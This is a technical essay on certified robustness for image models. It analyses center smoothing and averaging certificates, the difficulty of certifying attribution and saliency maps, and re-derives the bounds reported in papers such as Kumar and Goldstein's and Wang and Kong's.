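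The factor rises to 10 for distances that only approximately satisfy the triangle inequality, the main example being squared distances. On a line, the squared distance from 0 to 2 is 4, but the steps from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2 add up to only 2. Squared distances satisfy the inequality if its right-hand side is doubled. Two outputs in a ball of radius r can then be 2(r + r) = 4r apart, and applying the doubled inequality again through the meeting point gives 2(R̂ + 4R̂) = 10R̂. An exact center would give 2(R + R) = 4R.

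This factor of 10 is less of a loss than it looks, because most of it comes from measuring distance in squares. The square root of a sum of squares is a Euclidean distance, for which the factor is 3, and squaring that bound gives 9R̂. The approximate triangle inequality only raises the factor from 9 to 10.

Even a factor of 3 is a large loss when a simpler method is available. Median smoothing kept the box edge within 7.2 pixels, while center smoothing guarantees only 18 pixels with an exact center and 28 with the practical algorithm. Researchers have kept to the simpler operators for outputs with a fixed list of coordinates. For example, *Certified Human Trajectory Prediction* (2024), which bounds the predicted paths of pedestrians, considers only mean and median smoothing and calls them the two common choices.

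Using a sampled output as the center loosens the certificate more when outputs have many dimensions. If noisy outputs scatter independently in thousands of coordinates, almost all of them lie at about the same distance a from their mean, while any two of them are about 1.41a apart. A ball around the mean would have radius R = a and give a certified distance of 2a. A ball around a sampled output has a radius of 1.41a, which is tripled to give a certified distance of 4.2a. Two runs on the same input would also return outputs about 1.41a apart, so a substantial part of the certified distance accounts for the algorithm's own randomness. For Euclidean distance, existing algorithms can find a nearly optimal center, which would reduce the multiplier on the radius from 3 to nearly 2.

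High-dimensional outputs also need a lot of memory, because step 1 compares every output with every other. Kumar and Goldstein's variant for images keeps the same factors but draws about 30 candidate centers and compares only these with the large sample, which it can process in batches. At least half of the outputs lie in the ball the algorithm has to find, so the chance that all 30 candidates fall outside it is at most 2⁻³⁰, about one in a billion.

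### Faces, generated images and reconstructions

Kumar and Goldstein tested the method on 50 random inputs per experiment and reported medians. Certifying one input took one to three minutes on a single graphics card.

They first tested the method on MTCNN, an existing face detector, using photographs from CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. They measured the distance between boxes as one minus their intersection over union, and counted a missing box as no overlap. They certified changes of size 0.1 to 0.5, using 5,000 noisy copies to find the center and 10,000 to measure distances. With ε = 2σ, the median certified distance stayed below 0.2 throughout, so for a typical photograph, the box under attack must have an intersection over union of at least 0.8 with the original smoothed box.

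That figure shows that the detector was already very stable. A certified distance below 0.2 requires R̂ to be below 0.067, and at this setting R̂ is about the fifth-largest of 10,000 distances, so all but a handful of the noisy boxes must have overlapped the center box by more than 93%. This is plausible because a portrait usually has one large face. The crowded COCO images on which Chiang and colleagues certified an average precision of 4.2% are much harder. The two numbers also measure different things, since Chiang and colleagues measured overlap with the true box, whereas center smoothing compares two smoothed boxes with each other.

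The second test used BigGAN, a network that generates an image of 128 by 128 pixels from a vector of 128 numbers. Here the attacker changes the vector, and the certificate limits how different the generated image can look. The measure was LPIPS, a *perceptual distance*: a second network turns both images into feature vectors, and the distance is a weighted sum of the squared differences between them. This is the case with the factor of 10. The certified distance grew faster with ε than in the other experiments, although the smoothed images looked much like the originals. The certified changes were only 0.01 to 0.05 long. If the 128 numbers come from a standard normal distribution, the vector has a typical length of about 11, so even the largest of these changes is under half a percent of it. (The paper prints Δ = 0.8 for this experiment, which is impossible because Δ cannot exceed one half.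 The intended value was presumably 0.08.)

The remaining tests used small networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. One group of networks compressed each image to 256 numbers and restored it. The other group reconstructed each image from 256 random measurements, which the attacker changed. The certified changes ranged in size from 0.2 to 1.0, with ε/σ at 1.5 or 2.

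Kumar and Goldstein measured the results first by *total variation distance*, which subtracts one image from the other and adds up the jumps between neighbouring pixels of the difference, so brightening a whole image evenly doesn't count as a change. They compare their results with the largest possible distances, which they give as 1,458 for MNIST and 5,766 for CIFAR-10. By their own definition the maxima are twice as large, since the difference between two images can jump from −1 to 1. Only a pair of opposite checkerboards reaches the maximum, so a certified distance that is a small fraction of it may still permit visible damage.

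They then repeated the tests with angular distance, divided by 180 degrees so that it runs from 0 to 1, and found similar trends. This scale is easier to interpret because two images without negative pixel values are never more than 90 degrees apart, so a certified distance of 3R̂ excludes nothing once R̂ reaches 30 degrees. For vectors whose entries can have either sign, this happens when R̂ reaches 60 degrees. With Euclidean distance, the certificates were smaller than a general bound for averaged vectors.

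In all these experiments, a larger ratio of ε to σ gave a smaller certified distance. For a fixed ε, a larger ratio means weaker noise, which makes the outputs agree more closely but also requires the certifier to use a higher percentile. The closer agreement evidently had the stronger effect. Kumar and Goldstein had trained the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks on noisy inputs. Without this training, both the certified distance and the error from smoothing were larger, though the certificates still ruled out some outputs.

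### When the noisy outputs disagree

Center smoothing gives a useful certificate only if the base function's noisy outputs already lie close together. On a distance that runs from 0 to 1, the practical certificate is vacuous once R̂ reaches 1/3. At ε = σ, about 87% of the noisy outputs must therefore be less than 1/3 away from the center, and considerably closer for the guarantee to be useful. Attribution maps rarely agree this well under noise, which is a large part of why the method's guarantees for them are so weak.

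Abstention does not reveal this problem. SegCertify abstains on a pixel when the noisy labels disagree, but center smoothing only checks whether the sampled ball holds about half of the outputs. This check nearly always passes, even when the outputs are scattered across the whole space, so the user sees the disagreement only as a large certified distance.

A minority of deviating outputs is enough to raise R̂ to 1. If a detector picks a different object in 20% of the noisy copies, the smoothed box stays on the main object, but at ε = σ the 87th percentile falls among the boxes around the other object. Those boxes do not overlap the center box, so R̂ is 1. At ε = 2σ, a share of 2% has the same effect. Looseness in the proof is not the only cause. By the shift bound, an input change of length σ can raise a share of 20% to as much as 56%, and the center could then jump to the other object.

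*Latent Space Smoothing for Individually Fair Representations* (Peychev, Ruoss and colleagues, 2021) shows how much training can help with this. The goal was to prove that a classifier gives the same answer for all versions of a face that differ only in an attribute such as skin tone. A generative model produces these versions by moving along one direction in its internal space. A second network turns each version into a vector of 512 features, and center smoothing proves that all the vectors lie in a ball around the smoothed vector. If the classifier's certified radius, from ordinary randomized smoothing, is larger than the ball's radius, every version of the face must get the same label.

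With standard training, this procedure certified 0.6% of 312 test faces when the task was to detect a smile and the attribute was pale skin. With the same certification method, adding generated versions of the faces to the training data raised the share to 12.2%. Training the feature network explicitly to place the versions of a face close together raised it to 98.0%, while accuracy went from 86.3% to 85.9%. The result depends on the generative model, since the certificate covers only the variations that the model can produce. It also depends on using noise along a single direction, which is a much milder test than noise on every pixel.

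Training for agreement is the wrong remedy when several outputs are legitimate. A car at a junction may turn now or wait, and a predictor should report both possibilities. In *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions*, Figueiredo, Mathiesen and colleagues (2026) group the noisy outputs into clusters, discard outliers within each cluster and average the rest. The smoothed function returns one of these averages at random, with probability proportional to the cluster's size. The certificate is a lower bound on the probability that, after any input change up to the certified size, the result falls within a set of small regions, one for each cluster. In a simulated drone-control task, the method caused 90% fewer collisions than the best previous smoothing technique, which averaged across clusters and could steer the drone between two safe paths instead of along one. The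 guarantee is weaker in that an attacker may still shift the output from one region to another.

### Avoiding the triangle inequality

Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *LipSim*, call the center smoothing bound for perceptual distances "excessively loose" and blame the approximate triangle inequality. The bound is loose, but the difference between 9 and 10 suggests that the approximation is a minor cause. Most of the looseness comes from the high percentile, the sampled center and the worst-case argument at both ends of the move. They also object to the computation needed to sample for every input, which is harder to answer. They propose a network built so that its features can never move further than its input. It needs no sampling, but it has to replace the original model.

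Shao, Wang and Yan (2023), in *Robustness Certification for Structured Prediction with General Inputs via Safe Region Modeling*, also use an enclosing ball. As Ghazanfari and colleagues describe the method, it labels each noisy output 1 if it falls inside the ball and 0 otherwise, then applies the ordinary certificate for classifiers to that label. This bounds how often noisy outputs can leave the ball, without an argument that two balls meet. Ghazanfari and colleagues consider this bound loose as well.

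If the outputs are vectors and only their direction matters, averaging is another way to avoid the problem. *Feature-Space Smoothing* (Xia, Ding and colleagues, 2026) applies it to the image encoders of multimodal language models. The method scales every noisy feature vector to length 1, averages the vectors, and bounds the cosine similarity between the average after an attack and the original clean vector. The bound depends on the mean cosine between noisy and clean vectors. If this mean is 0.9, the guaranteed cosine at ε = σ is 0.48.

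Center smoothing would give a weaker guarantee than averaging on the same vectors. Suppose each noisy vector has a cosine of 0.9 with the clean one, an angle of about 26 degrees, and their deviations are otherwise unrelated. Two noisy vectors are then about 36 degrees apart. The certified angle would be three times this, or 108 degrees, which guarantees a cosine of only −0.3. With an exact center, the certified angle would be twice 26 degrees and the guaranteed cosine 0.62, which is better than the bound from averaging.

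## What makes an attribution map hard to certify

A cosine of 0.9 between noisy and clean attribution maps would be unusually high. Gradients can point in quite different directions at neighbouring inputs, and people disagree about which changes to a map matter. These problems weaken a certificate regardless of the proof method.

### No correct map to preserve

A classifier's certificate can guarantee that the label stays the same, but an attribution map has no equally obvious property to certify. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every method depends on assumptions, such as the choice of reference input, so it usually makes little sense to ask which of two maps is correct. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between maps of the same prediction was below 0.5.

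The certifier therefore has to choose what counts as the same map, and different criteria can give conflicting results. Take a map with the scores (4, 3). Doubling both scores to (8, 6) moves the map a Euclidean distance of 5, but the features keep their relative importance and the cosine similarity stays at 1. Swapping the scores to (3, 4) moves the map only 1.4 and leaves the cosine similarity at 0.96, but it changes which feature ranks first. *A Practical Upper Bound for the Worst-Case Attribution Deviations* (2023) lists earlier training methods that limit how much the map changes in l1 distance, l2 distance or direction.

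Even when an attribution map stays exactly the same, the model's behaviour can differ. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves this for a class of methods that includes integrated gradients. Suppose one model's output rises steadily from 0 to 1 as a feature goes from 0 to 1, while another model's output climbs to 1.5 halfway and then falls back to 1. Integrated gradients with reference 0 gives the feature an attribution of 1 in both models. Yet near the end of the range, a slight increase in the feature raises the first model's output and lowers the second's.

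### Direction, order and near-ties

Software nearly always rescales a map before displaying it, and often clips the highest values. *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (Levine, Singla and Feizi, 2019) concludes that the absolute size of the scores means little. Readers use the relative sizes of the scores, which give the map its direction, or just their order. Both can change a lot when the scores change very little.

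The same change can turn a short map further than a long one. If a map of length L changes by a distance e smaller than L, its direction turns by at most arcsin(e/L). A change of 0.01 at right angles turns a gradient of length 1 by 0.6 degrees, but it turns a gradient of length 0.01 by 45 degrees. If the change is longer than the gradient, the new gradient can point anywhere. Gradients are very short wherever the score has levelled off. *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues, 2019) proves a limit on how far a normalized gradient can turn, but the proof requires the gradient's length before normalization to stay above a fixed minimum around the input.

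The ranking of features in an attribution map is fragile because many scores are nearly tied. A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 values. If their scores are evenly spread between 0 and 1, neighbours in the ranking differ by less than 0.00001, so a change of that size can swap them. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026) simulated a milder version of this in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*. As they added features without widening the range of scores, fewer of the top places kept a reliable order over repeated runs of the attribution method.

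Features that carry the same information also produce near-ties. Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, give the example of a temperature recorded in both Celsius and Fahrenheit. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) contains a machine-checked proof that no ranking of such features can be faithful, stable and complete. Suppose two equally good models rely on the two features in opposite orders. A faithful ranking must match each model's order, a stable one must be the same for both models, and a complete one must put one feature first. The theorem concerns stability across models, not across inputs, but it suggests leaving near-ties unordered, a form of abstention that also suits certificates.

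### Bounded scores, unbounded gradients

The Gaussian shift bound covers averages of quantities with known limits, such as class probabilities, but limiting a probability does not limit its gradient. Suppose the probability of a class is 0.5 + 0.001 sin(1000x). It stays between 0.499 and 0.501, but its gradient is cos(1000x), which ranges from −1 to 1 and can reverse completely when x moves by about 0.003. If the frequency were a million instead of a thousand, the gradient would reach 1,000.

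Such effects can be large in real networks. Dombrowski and colleagues tested six attribution methods, each on 100 pairs of ImageNet images. They changed one image in each pair almost imperceptibly, until its map resembled the other image's map. No predicted label changed, and the network's output vector typically moved by only about 0.001. In one demonstration, the new map showed the words "this explanation was manipulated".

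*Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) shows that bounding the score's second derivatives, which measure its curvature, limits how much a gradient map can change. Many image classifiers have no such bound because they use ReLU units, which compute max(z, 0) and have a kink at zero. The score max(x₁, x₂) has the same kind of kink where x₁ = x₂. When x₂ overtakes x₁, the gradient jumps from (1, 0) to (0, 1), a turn of 90 degrees, although the score doesn't jump.

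Averaging over noise removes the kinks. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves a limit on how fast a SmoothGrad map can change. The limit doesn't depend on the number of features, but it is proportional to the largest gradient divided by σ. The certifier therefore still needs a bound on the gradient, which is hard to obtain for a deep network.

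The average gradient of a class probability over Gaussian noise is also the gradient of the average probability, so it can never be longer than 0.40/σ, and an input change of length ε moves it by at most 0.48ε/σ². These bounds limit the raw scores but not necessarily their direction. At ε = σ, the permitted movement is longer than any possible average gradient, so the map could point in any direction. Certifiers usually rescale each noisy map before averaging so that its entries or its length have a known limit. The shift bound then applies, but rescaling brings back the division by a length that may be close to zero.

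### Scatter in high dimensions

The gradients at different noisy copies of an input rarely agree. A ReLU network is linear within each of very many small regions (Wang, Fredrikson and Datta, 2021, *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*), and its gradient generally differs between regions. Noise moves the input across many of these regions and may also change the prediction. In an example from Kiourti and colleagues, Gaussian noise with σ = 0.04 left only about 25 of 1,000 noisy copies of an image correctly classified. If each map is computed for the predicted class, most of the maps in such a sample are for a wrong label.

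High dimension makes the disagreement worse. The cosine between two random directions in n dimensions is typically about 1/√n. In 150,528 dimensions that is about 0.0026, so unrelated maps are almost exactly 90 degrees apart.

Suppose that each noisy map, scaled to length 1, has cosine a with some shared direction, and that the remaining parts of the maps are unrelated to each other. Two noisy maps then have cosine a² with each other, because only their shared parts contribute. In the average of many maps, the unrelated parts cancel, which leaves a vector of length a. If a is 0.5, any two maps are about 76 degrees apart, and the average of many maps has length 0.5.

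The table shows the largest turn each method allows at ε = σ. "No limit" means the argument doesn't rule out any direction.

| a | Angle between two noisy maps | Center smoothing, sampled center | Center smoothing, exact center | Averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 36° | 108° | 52° | 61° |
| 0.7 | 61° | no limit | 91° | 88° |
| 0.5 | 76° | no limit | 120° | no limit |
| 0.3 | 85° | no limit | 145° | no limit |

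With a sampled center, the certificate triples the angle between two noisy maps, so it is vacuous at a = 0.7. An exact center gives a tighter certificate, but at a = 0.5 it still allows a cosine of −0.5.

Averaging fails because a short average is easy to reverse. The components of the noisy maps along the old average lie between −1 and 1, and their mean, a, is the length of that average. At ε = σ, the shift bound allows a mean of 0.5 to fall to −0.26, so the new average could point the opposite way. Averaging guarantees a turn of less than 90 degrees only if a exceeds 0.68. At ε = σ/4, a only has to exceed 0.20, but the certificate covers much smaller changes. Drawing more noisy copies doesn't help, since a depends on the model and the noise level, not on the sample size. The deviations in real maps are partly related, so the table is only a guide to the angles measured in the next two sections.

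### Estimating 150,528 scores

A certificate for the ranking needs an estimate of every averaged score, and all the estimates have to be good at once. For n scores between 0 and 1, q noisy copies and confidence p, Levine and colleagues allow for an error in each score of

$$c=\sqrt{\frac{\ln\big(2n/(1-p)\big)}{2q}}.$$

With n = 150,528, 95% confidence and the 50 copies that SmoothGrad suggested, c is 0.395. Two averaged scores, on a scale of 0 to 1, must then differ by at least 0.79 for the certifier to rank them. With 8,192 copies, c falls to 0.031.

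The error grows slowly with the number of scores, n, because n appears inside a logarithm. Even a single score estimated from 50 noisy copies would have an error of 0.19. The bigger problem is that averaged scores may be small and close together. If they all lie below 0.05, for example, an error of 0.031 is too large to order any pair. Reducing the error to 0.001 would take 7.8 million noisy copies, each requiring a forward and backward pass through the network to compute a gradient. A certificate for one number, such as the cosine with a fixed map, avoids most of this computation but guarantees nothing about any particular pixel.

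### Four tests of a useful certificate

Four tests help to tell whether a certificate is useful to someone who reads the map.

The certified radius should be comparable to the size of real attacks. The attack by Ghorbani and colleagues can move an image a distance of about 12, while Levine and colleagues report certificates for changes of 0.03, about 400 times shorter. Stronger noise cannot close this gap. For a class label, 100,000 copies allow a radius of up to 3.8σ. Even at that ratio, a radius of 12 needs σ above 3, which is three times the full brightness range of a pixel and would make any image unrecognizable. A fairer comparison would be with the shortest l2 change known to alter the map visibly, and papers on certificates should report that figure.

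The guaranteed similarity should also be high enough to exclude maps that a reader would call different. This is hard for maps of absolute values because even unrelated ones can be similar. If the scores are the absolute values of independent normal variables, two unrelated maps have a cosine of about 0.64. In *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) compared maps from a trained network with maps from a copy whose last layer they had randomized. For gradients and integrated gradients, with or without SmoothGrad, the average rank correlation was between 0.10 and 0.18 when the maps kept their signs and between 0.57 and 0.62 when they used absolute values. A guaranteed correlation of 0.5 between maps of absolute values would therefore not exclude the typical map from a partly randomized network.

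A constant map should not score well, because it contains no information about the input. But it is perfectly stable, as both Yeh and colleagues and *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations* (2019) point out. Nearly constant maps are harder to rule out. The maps (3, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 3) have a cosine of 0, but adding 10 to every score raises it to 0.98 while preserving the order within each map. Sengupta and colleagues exclude constant maps by requiring the map to change by at least c times the change in the model's output, for some positive c. Since c can be arbitrarily small, a nearly constant map may still pass. Such maps also turn up among the pixel-level certificates discussed later. A better safeguard is to compare the guaranteed similarity with the similarity between maps of unrelated images.

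Finally, the certified map should describe the model in use. For example, the score |x| has gradient 1 at x = 0.1, but SmoothGrad with σ = 1 returns 0.08, because almost half of the noisy copies fall on the other side of zero, where the slope is −1. The small value is stable and correctly describes the smoothed model, but someone using the original model would wrongly conclude that the feature hardly matters. Deploying the smoothed model would remove the mismatch but reduce accuracy. In *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025) criticise earlier certificates for relying on heavily smoothed classifiers, and find that mild smoothing gives a better trade-off.

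### Should an explanation be stable at all?

All of this assumes that stability is desirable. *ExSum* (2022) argues that stability generally conflicts with correctness. Its example is a decision tree that first splits on a single feature. Two inputs with values of 2.99 and 3.01 for that feature go down different branches, where the model probably uses quite different features for each. A correct explanation has to change too, however close the inputs are.

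Sengupta and colleagues turn this into a theorem. If the model's output jumps by at least η under arbitrarily small input changes, then under their condition on c the map must change by at least cη, so it cannot be stable at that point. However, the condition assumes most of the conclusion. If a model outputs 1 when a temperature exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, a map that gives all the credit to temperature is right on both sides of the jump and doesn't need to change. Only a change in the features the model uses, as in the tree, justifies a different map.

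*On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018) makes the classic case for stability, arguing that if a slight change to the input barely affects the prediction, it should barely affect the explanation either. Ghorbani and colleagues give a practical reason, which is that a doctor may use the map to decide where to take a biopsy. *ExSum* concedes that erratic behaviour is harder to understand because patterns that generalize are harder to find.

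*What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) accepts that the trade-off is inevitable when the model itself is too sensitive, and considers unstable explanations of robust models the more interesting problem. *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (2018) found that most of the methods it tested were unstable even when the underlying model was robust.

Yeh and colleagues provide the best evidence that some instability carries no useful information. They measured *infidelity*, the error in a map's prediction of how a model's output changes when the input changes substantially. For gradient maps on the MNIST digits, SmoothGrad reduced the largest change in the map under small perturbations from 0.86 to 0.23, and infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. For gradients multiplied by the image on ImageNet, it roughly halved the largest change, from 1.16 to 0.59, while infidelity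 barely changed, from 0.25 to 0.24. Because infidelity is measured over large input changes, it favours maps that describe a neighbourhood over maps that describe a single point.

Wang and colleagues question whether the gradient at a single point explains a decision. In a ReLU network, that gradient may be perpendicular to the extension of a decision boundary into a region the boundary itself doesn't reach. On ImageNet, the distance between the gradient at an input and the gradient at the nearest boundary point they could find was 8.48 for a standard network and 0.41 for one trained to resist l2 attacks. Part of that difference may be due to shorter gradients in the second network.

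Much of the disagreement is about what the map is for. An abrupt change is informative to someone who wants the exact slope at one input. But someone who asks for a certificate usually wants to know what the model relies on for all similar-looking inputs, so it is reasonable to require stability. Where the model really switches strategies, as at the split in the tree, abstaining or returning both maps would be better than returning a stable blend that describes neither branch.

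Recent measures of stability are designed to separate these cases. *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* (Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) compares the change in a map with the change in the input, in the model's internal representation or in its output, which allows a map to change more where the model does. Kiourti and colleagues compare maps only between inputs with nearly the same class score, and train a separate generator for each image to produce such inputs.

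Sengupta and colleagues measure the average change D in an attribution map under small random perturbations and report its stability as 1/(1 + D). If each change lies between 0 and 1, about 740 random perturbations are enough to estimate D to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, whatever the number of features. (The paper's table gives about 600, which fits a one-sided bound.) This takes far less computation than a certificate, but D can be small even when an attacker could choose a perturbation that changes the map a lot. If 99% of perturbations leave the map unchanged and 1% change it by the maximum of 1, the reported stability is 0.99.

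## Center smoothing tested on saliency maps

Wang and Kong (2024), in *Certified $\ell_2$ Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions*, applied center smoothing to attribution maps and judged its bound too loose to be meaningful. This helps motivate their own certificate, which bounds the angle between averaged maps. Their evidence is one row of five numbers in an appendix, and the numbers are certainly bad, but it is less clear why. Some of the looseness comes from the distance they chose, and some comes from maps that differ from one another under noise, which changing the distance would not fix.

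### Five bounds for one network

The test used a network for MNIST digits trained with IG-NORM, a method that penalizes changes in integrated gradients when the input changes slightly. Its maps should have been steadier than an ordinary network's, although the test used input gradients (*saliency maps*) rather than integrated gradients. The noise level σ equaled the certified input change ε throughout. Wang and Kong bounded the *cosine distance*, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity of the maps before and after an attack, and the last two columns convert their bounds.

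| ε (= σ) | Bound on cosine distance | Guaranteed cosine | Largest turn allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.207 | −0.207 | 102° |
| 0.2 | 1.729 | −0.729 | 137° |
| 0.3 | 1.843 | −0.843 | 147° |
| 0.4 | 1.907 | −0.907 | 155° |
| 0.5 | 1.998 | −0.998 | 176° |

Wang and Kong call all five bounds trivial because they consider only cosines between 0 and 1. This is correct for maps of absolute values, whose cosine distance cannot exceed 1. But their appendix defines a saliency map as the plain gradient, which has positive and negative entries. The cosine distance between two such maps can reach 2, so strictly speaking none of the five bounds is trivial.

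These bounds exclude very few maps, though. Unrelated signed maps are about 90 degrees apart, and even the bound for ε = 0.1 allows a map to turn by 102 degrees. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and in that many dimensions fewer than one random direction in 100 million is more than 102 degrees from a given map (a cosine below −0.207). An attacker could therefore replace the map with almost any unrelated one without violating the certificate. At ε = 0.5, the certificate excludes only maps within 4 degrees of an exact reversal.

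### Using the angle instead

The proof of center smoothing relies on the triangle inequality, which cosine distance does not satisfy. For three vectors in a plane at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, each 45-degree step has a cosine distance of 0.29, but the distance from the first vector to the last is 1. Wang and Kong therefore used the relaxed version of the method, which has a larger multiplier.

They could have avoided this by using the angle itself, since two 45-degree angles add up to 90 degrees. Kumar and Goldstein had already certified angular distance for the outputs of their image networks.

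Schubert (2021), in *A Triangle Inequality for Cosine Similarity*, worked out how much the choice matters. Given the cosines of a first vector with a second and of the second with a third, what is the lowest possible cosine between the first and the third? Adding the angles gives the tightest possible answer. Adding Euclidean distances between the normalized vectors gives a bound that can be lower by as much as 0.5. The gap is largest when both angles are 60 degrees, where the Euclidean bound is −1 and the angular bound is −0.5. (The paper prints 0 for the angular bound, but the cosine of 120 degrees is −0.5, which also fits the stated gap.)

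Changing the distance would not require running the network again. A larger cosine distance always means a larger angle, so sorting the noisy maps by either one gives the same order. The algorithm therefore chooses the same center, and the same map sits at the 87th percentile, roughly the one required when ε equals σ. Only the later arithmetic differs, so the certificates can be recalculated from the published bounds if the multiplier is known. The conversion is exact for a single image or a median over images, but approximate for means. Wang and Kong don't specify whether their published bounds are means.

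The gain from using the angle instead of cosine distance depends on the *spread*, the angle around the chosen center within which about 87% of the noisy maps fall. If the spread is 5 degrees, multiplying the cosine distance by 10 gives a certified bound of 15.9 degrees on how far the map can turn, and tripling the angle gives 15. If the spread is 35 degrees, the bounds are 144 degrees with cosine distance and 105 with the angle. Cosine distance therefore gives a much looser bound only when the noisy maps already disagree considerably.

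### The missing multiplier

Wang and Kong write that they added a multiplier of 2 but don't give the total factor. The proof requires a factor of 10 for the practical algorithm, which uses a sampled map as the center. If they used 10, the first bound, 1.207, implies a radius of 0.1207 in cosine distance, or a spread of 28 degrees. The map can then turn by up to three times that angle, or 85 degrees, so the guaranteed cosine is 0.08. With an exact center and the same spread, it could turn by up to twice the angle, or 57 degrees, and the guaranteed cosine would be 0.55.

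They may instead have doubled the usual factor of 3 and multiplied by 6. The existing proof doesn't support a factor of 6 for cosine distance with a sampled center, but the mistake would be easy to make. A third possibility, from reading the sentence literally, is a total factor of only 2. The table compares all three, using values recalculated from the published bounds. Neither paper reports these values.

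| Assumed multiplier | ε | Implied spread | Cosine, sampled center (angle × 3) | Cosine, exact center (angle × 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 28° | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 37° | −0.35 | 0.28 |
| 6 | 0.1 | 37° | −0.36 | 0.28 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 48° | −0.81 | −0.11 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 67° | no limit | −0.69 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 90° | no limit | −1.00 |

If the multiplier was 10, much of the looseness was avoidable. The exact-center figures may even be too pessimistic, because a noisy map usually lies closer to an exact center than to another noisy map. If the maps' deviations from a shared direction are unrelated, the guaranteed cosine rises to a respectable 0.76 at ε = 0.1 and 0.60 at ε = 0.5.

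But a multiplier of 10 fits the pattern of the bounds poorly. The noise becomes five times as strong as ε rises from 0.1 to 0.5. At σ = 0.5 the noise vector has a length of about 14, while a typical MNIST digit has a length of about 9, so the network's input is mostly noise. Yet a multiplier of 10 would imply that the spread grows only from 28 to 37 degrees over this range, and that the bounds level off by coincidence just below 2, the largest possible cosine distance.

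Two other explanations need no coincidence. The first is that strong noise made the maps unrelated. With a total factor of 2, the spread approaches 90 degrees, as it would for unrelated maps, and twice their cosine distance is exactly 2. The second is that Wang and Kong may have cut off every bound at 2, in which case the later entries are little help in judging how far the maps had spread. Under either explanation, the maps disagreed more than the top rows of the table suggest, at least at the higher noise levels. Scatter therefore seems more likely than not to have been the main problem at ε = 0.5. At ε = 0.1 it's hard to tell, since the implied spread is anywhere from 28 to 67 degrees.

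### Noisy maps within 12 degrees

The same arithmetic, run backwards, gives how closely the noisy maps must agree for a certificate to be useful. A guaranteed cosine of 0.8 allows a turn of up to 36.9 degrees. With a factor of 3, about 87% of the noisy maps must lie within a third of that angle, 12.3 degrees, of the chosen center when ε equals σ.

The averaging certificate of Xia and colleagues provides a check, because its proof doesn't use the triangle inequality. To guarantee a cosine of 0.8 at ε = σ, it requires a mean cosine of at least 0.977 (12.2 degrees) between noisy and clean vectors. The next table gives the requirements for other targets, also calculated.

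| Guaranteed cosine | Spread allowed, sampled center | Spread allowed, exact center | Averaging: angle equivalent to the mean cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 8.6° | 12.9° | 7.3° |
| 0.8 | 12.3° | 18.4° | 12.2° |
| 0.5 | 20° | 30° | 25° |
| 0 | 30° | 45° | 47° |

Twelve degrees is a strict requirement. If the maps deviate from a shared direction in unrelated ways, each map's deviation can be only about 15% as long as the shared part. With an exact center, this limit rises to a third.

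Certifying a smaller input change with the same noise may not help much. At ε = σ/4, only about 65% of the noisy maps have to be within 12.3 degrees of the center. But in high dimensions, most of the maps tend to lie at nearly the same distance from the center, so if that angle is too small to contain 87% of them, it may also be too small to contain 65%. With the usual allowance for sampling error, the required share never drops below 55%, even as ε approaches zero.

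Measurements of other network outputs suggest that such agreement is rare without special training. Xia and colleagues tested three image encoders, each on 2,500 ImageNet images, and counted the images with a guaranteed cosine above 0.5. At ε = σ, such a guarantee requires a mean noisy cosine of about 0.91. At most 2% of images qualified with the unmodified encoders. They then added a denoiser before each encoder and a correction module after it, both trained on noisy images, and the share rose to between 22% and 82%, depending on the encoder and the noise level. Gradients are probably harder to stabilize than these features, since gradients can jump where the output does not.

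Training also strongly affects gradients. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) tracks *gradient alignment*, the cosine between a network's gradients at an input and at a random point nearby. When a network was trained on adversarial examples made in a single step, its alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within one pass over the training data, as it lost its robustness to stronger attacks. In a simpler network that had failed in the same way, switching off one filter raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71.

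If all pairs of noisy maps had a cosine of 0.95, center smoothing with a sampled center would guarantee a cosine of 0.58. So even the aligned network would miss the 0.8 target. Its alignment was also measured under small perturbations rather than the noise a certifier adds. Still, the fall from 0.95 to 0.05 in the same network is a good reason not to generalize from a single trained model.

### How far the test can be generalized

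Wang and Kong tested only one ratio of ε to σ, probably an unfavourable one. In Kumar and Goldstein's experiments, larger ratios gave smaller certified distances. For example, one could certify an input change of 0.2 with σ = 0.1 instead of 0.2. The certifier would then need roughly the 98.5th percentile of the distances instead of the 87th, but the noise would be half as strong. With a multiplier of 10, the 87th percentile was 28 degrees at σ = 0.1 and 34 degrees at σ = 0.2. The weaker noise would therefore give a smaller certified distance as long as its 98.5th percentile stayed below 34 degrees, which seems plausible for maps that all scatter by similar amounts.

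The comparison with their own certificate also mixes different test conditions. They evaluated that certificate on integrated gradients, with noise vectors at most 3.5 long on MNIST. The center smoothing test used plain gradients and noise vectors between about 2.8 and 14 long. Center smoothing can't use the weaker noise at some attack sizes, because its percentile would exceed 100. At ε = 0.5, it needs a σ of at least about 0.18, even with a million noisy copies. That σ gives noise vectors about 5 long, which is still much shorter than 14.

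It's also unclear which function Wang and Kong smoothed. The table labels the maps "SmoothSM", their name for gradients averaged over noise. If they applied center smoothing to these averaged gradients, the scatter is more worrying, because averaging should already have removed much of the disagreement. If the label refers to the output of center smoothing, they did not try the obvious improvement of averaging the gradients first.

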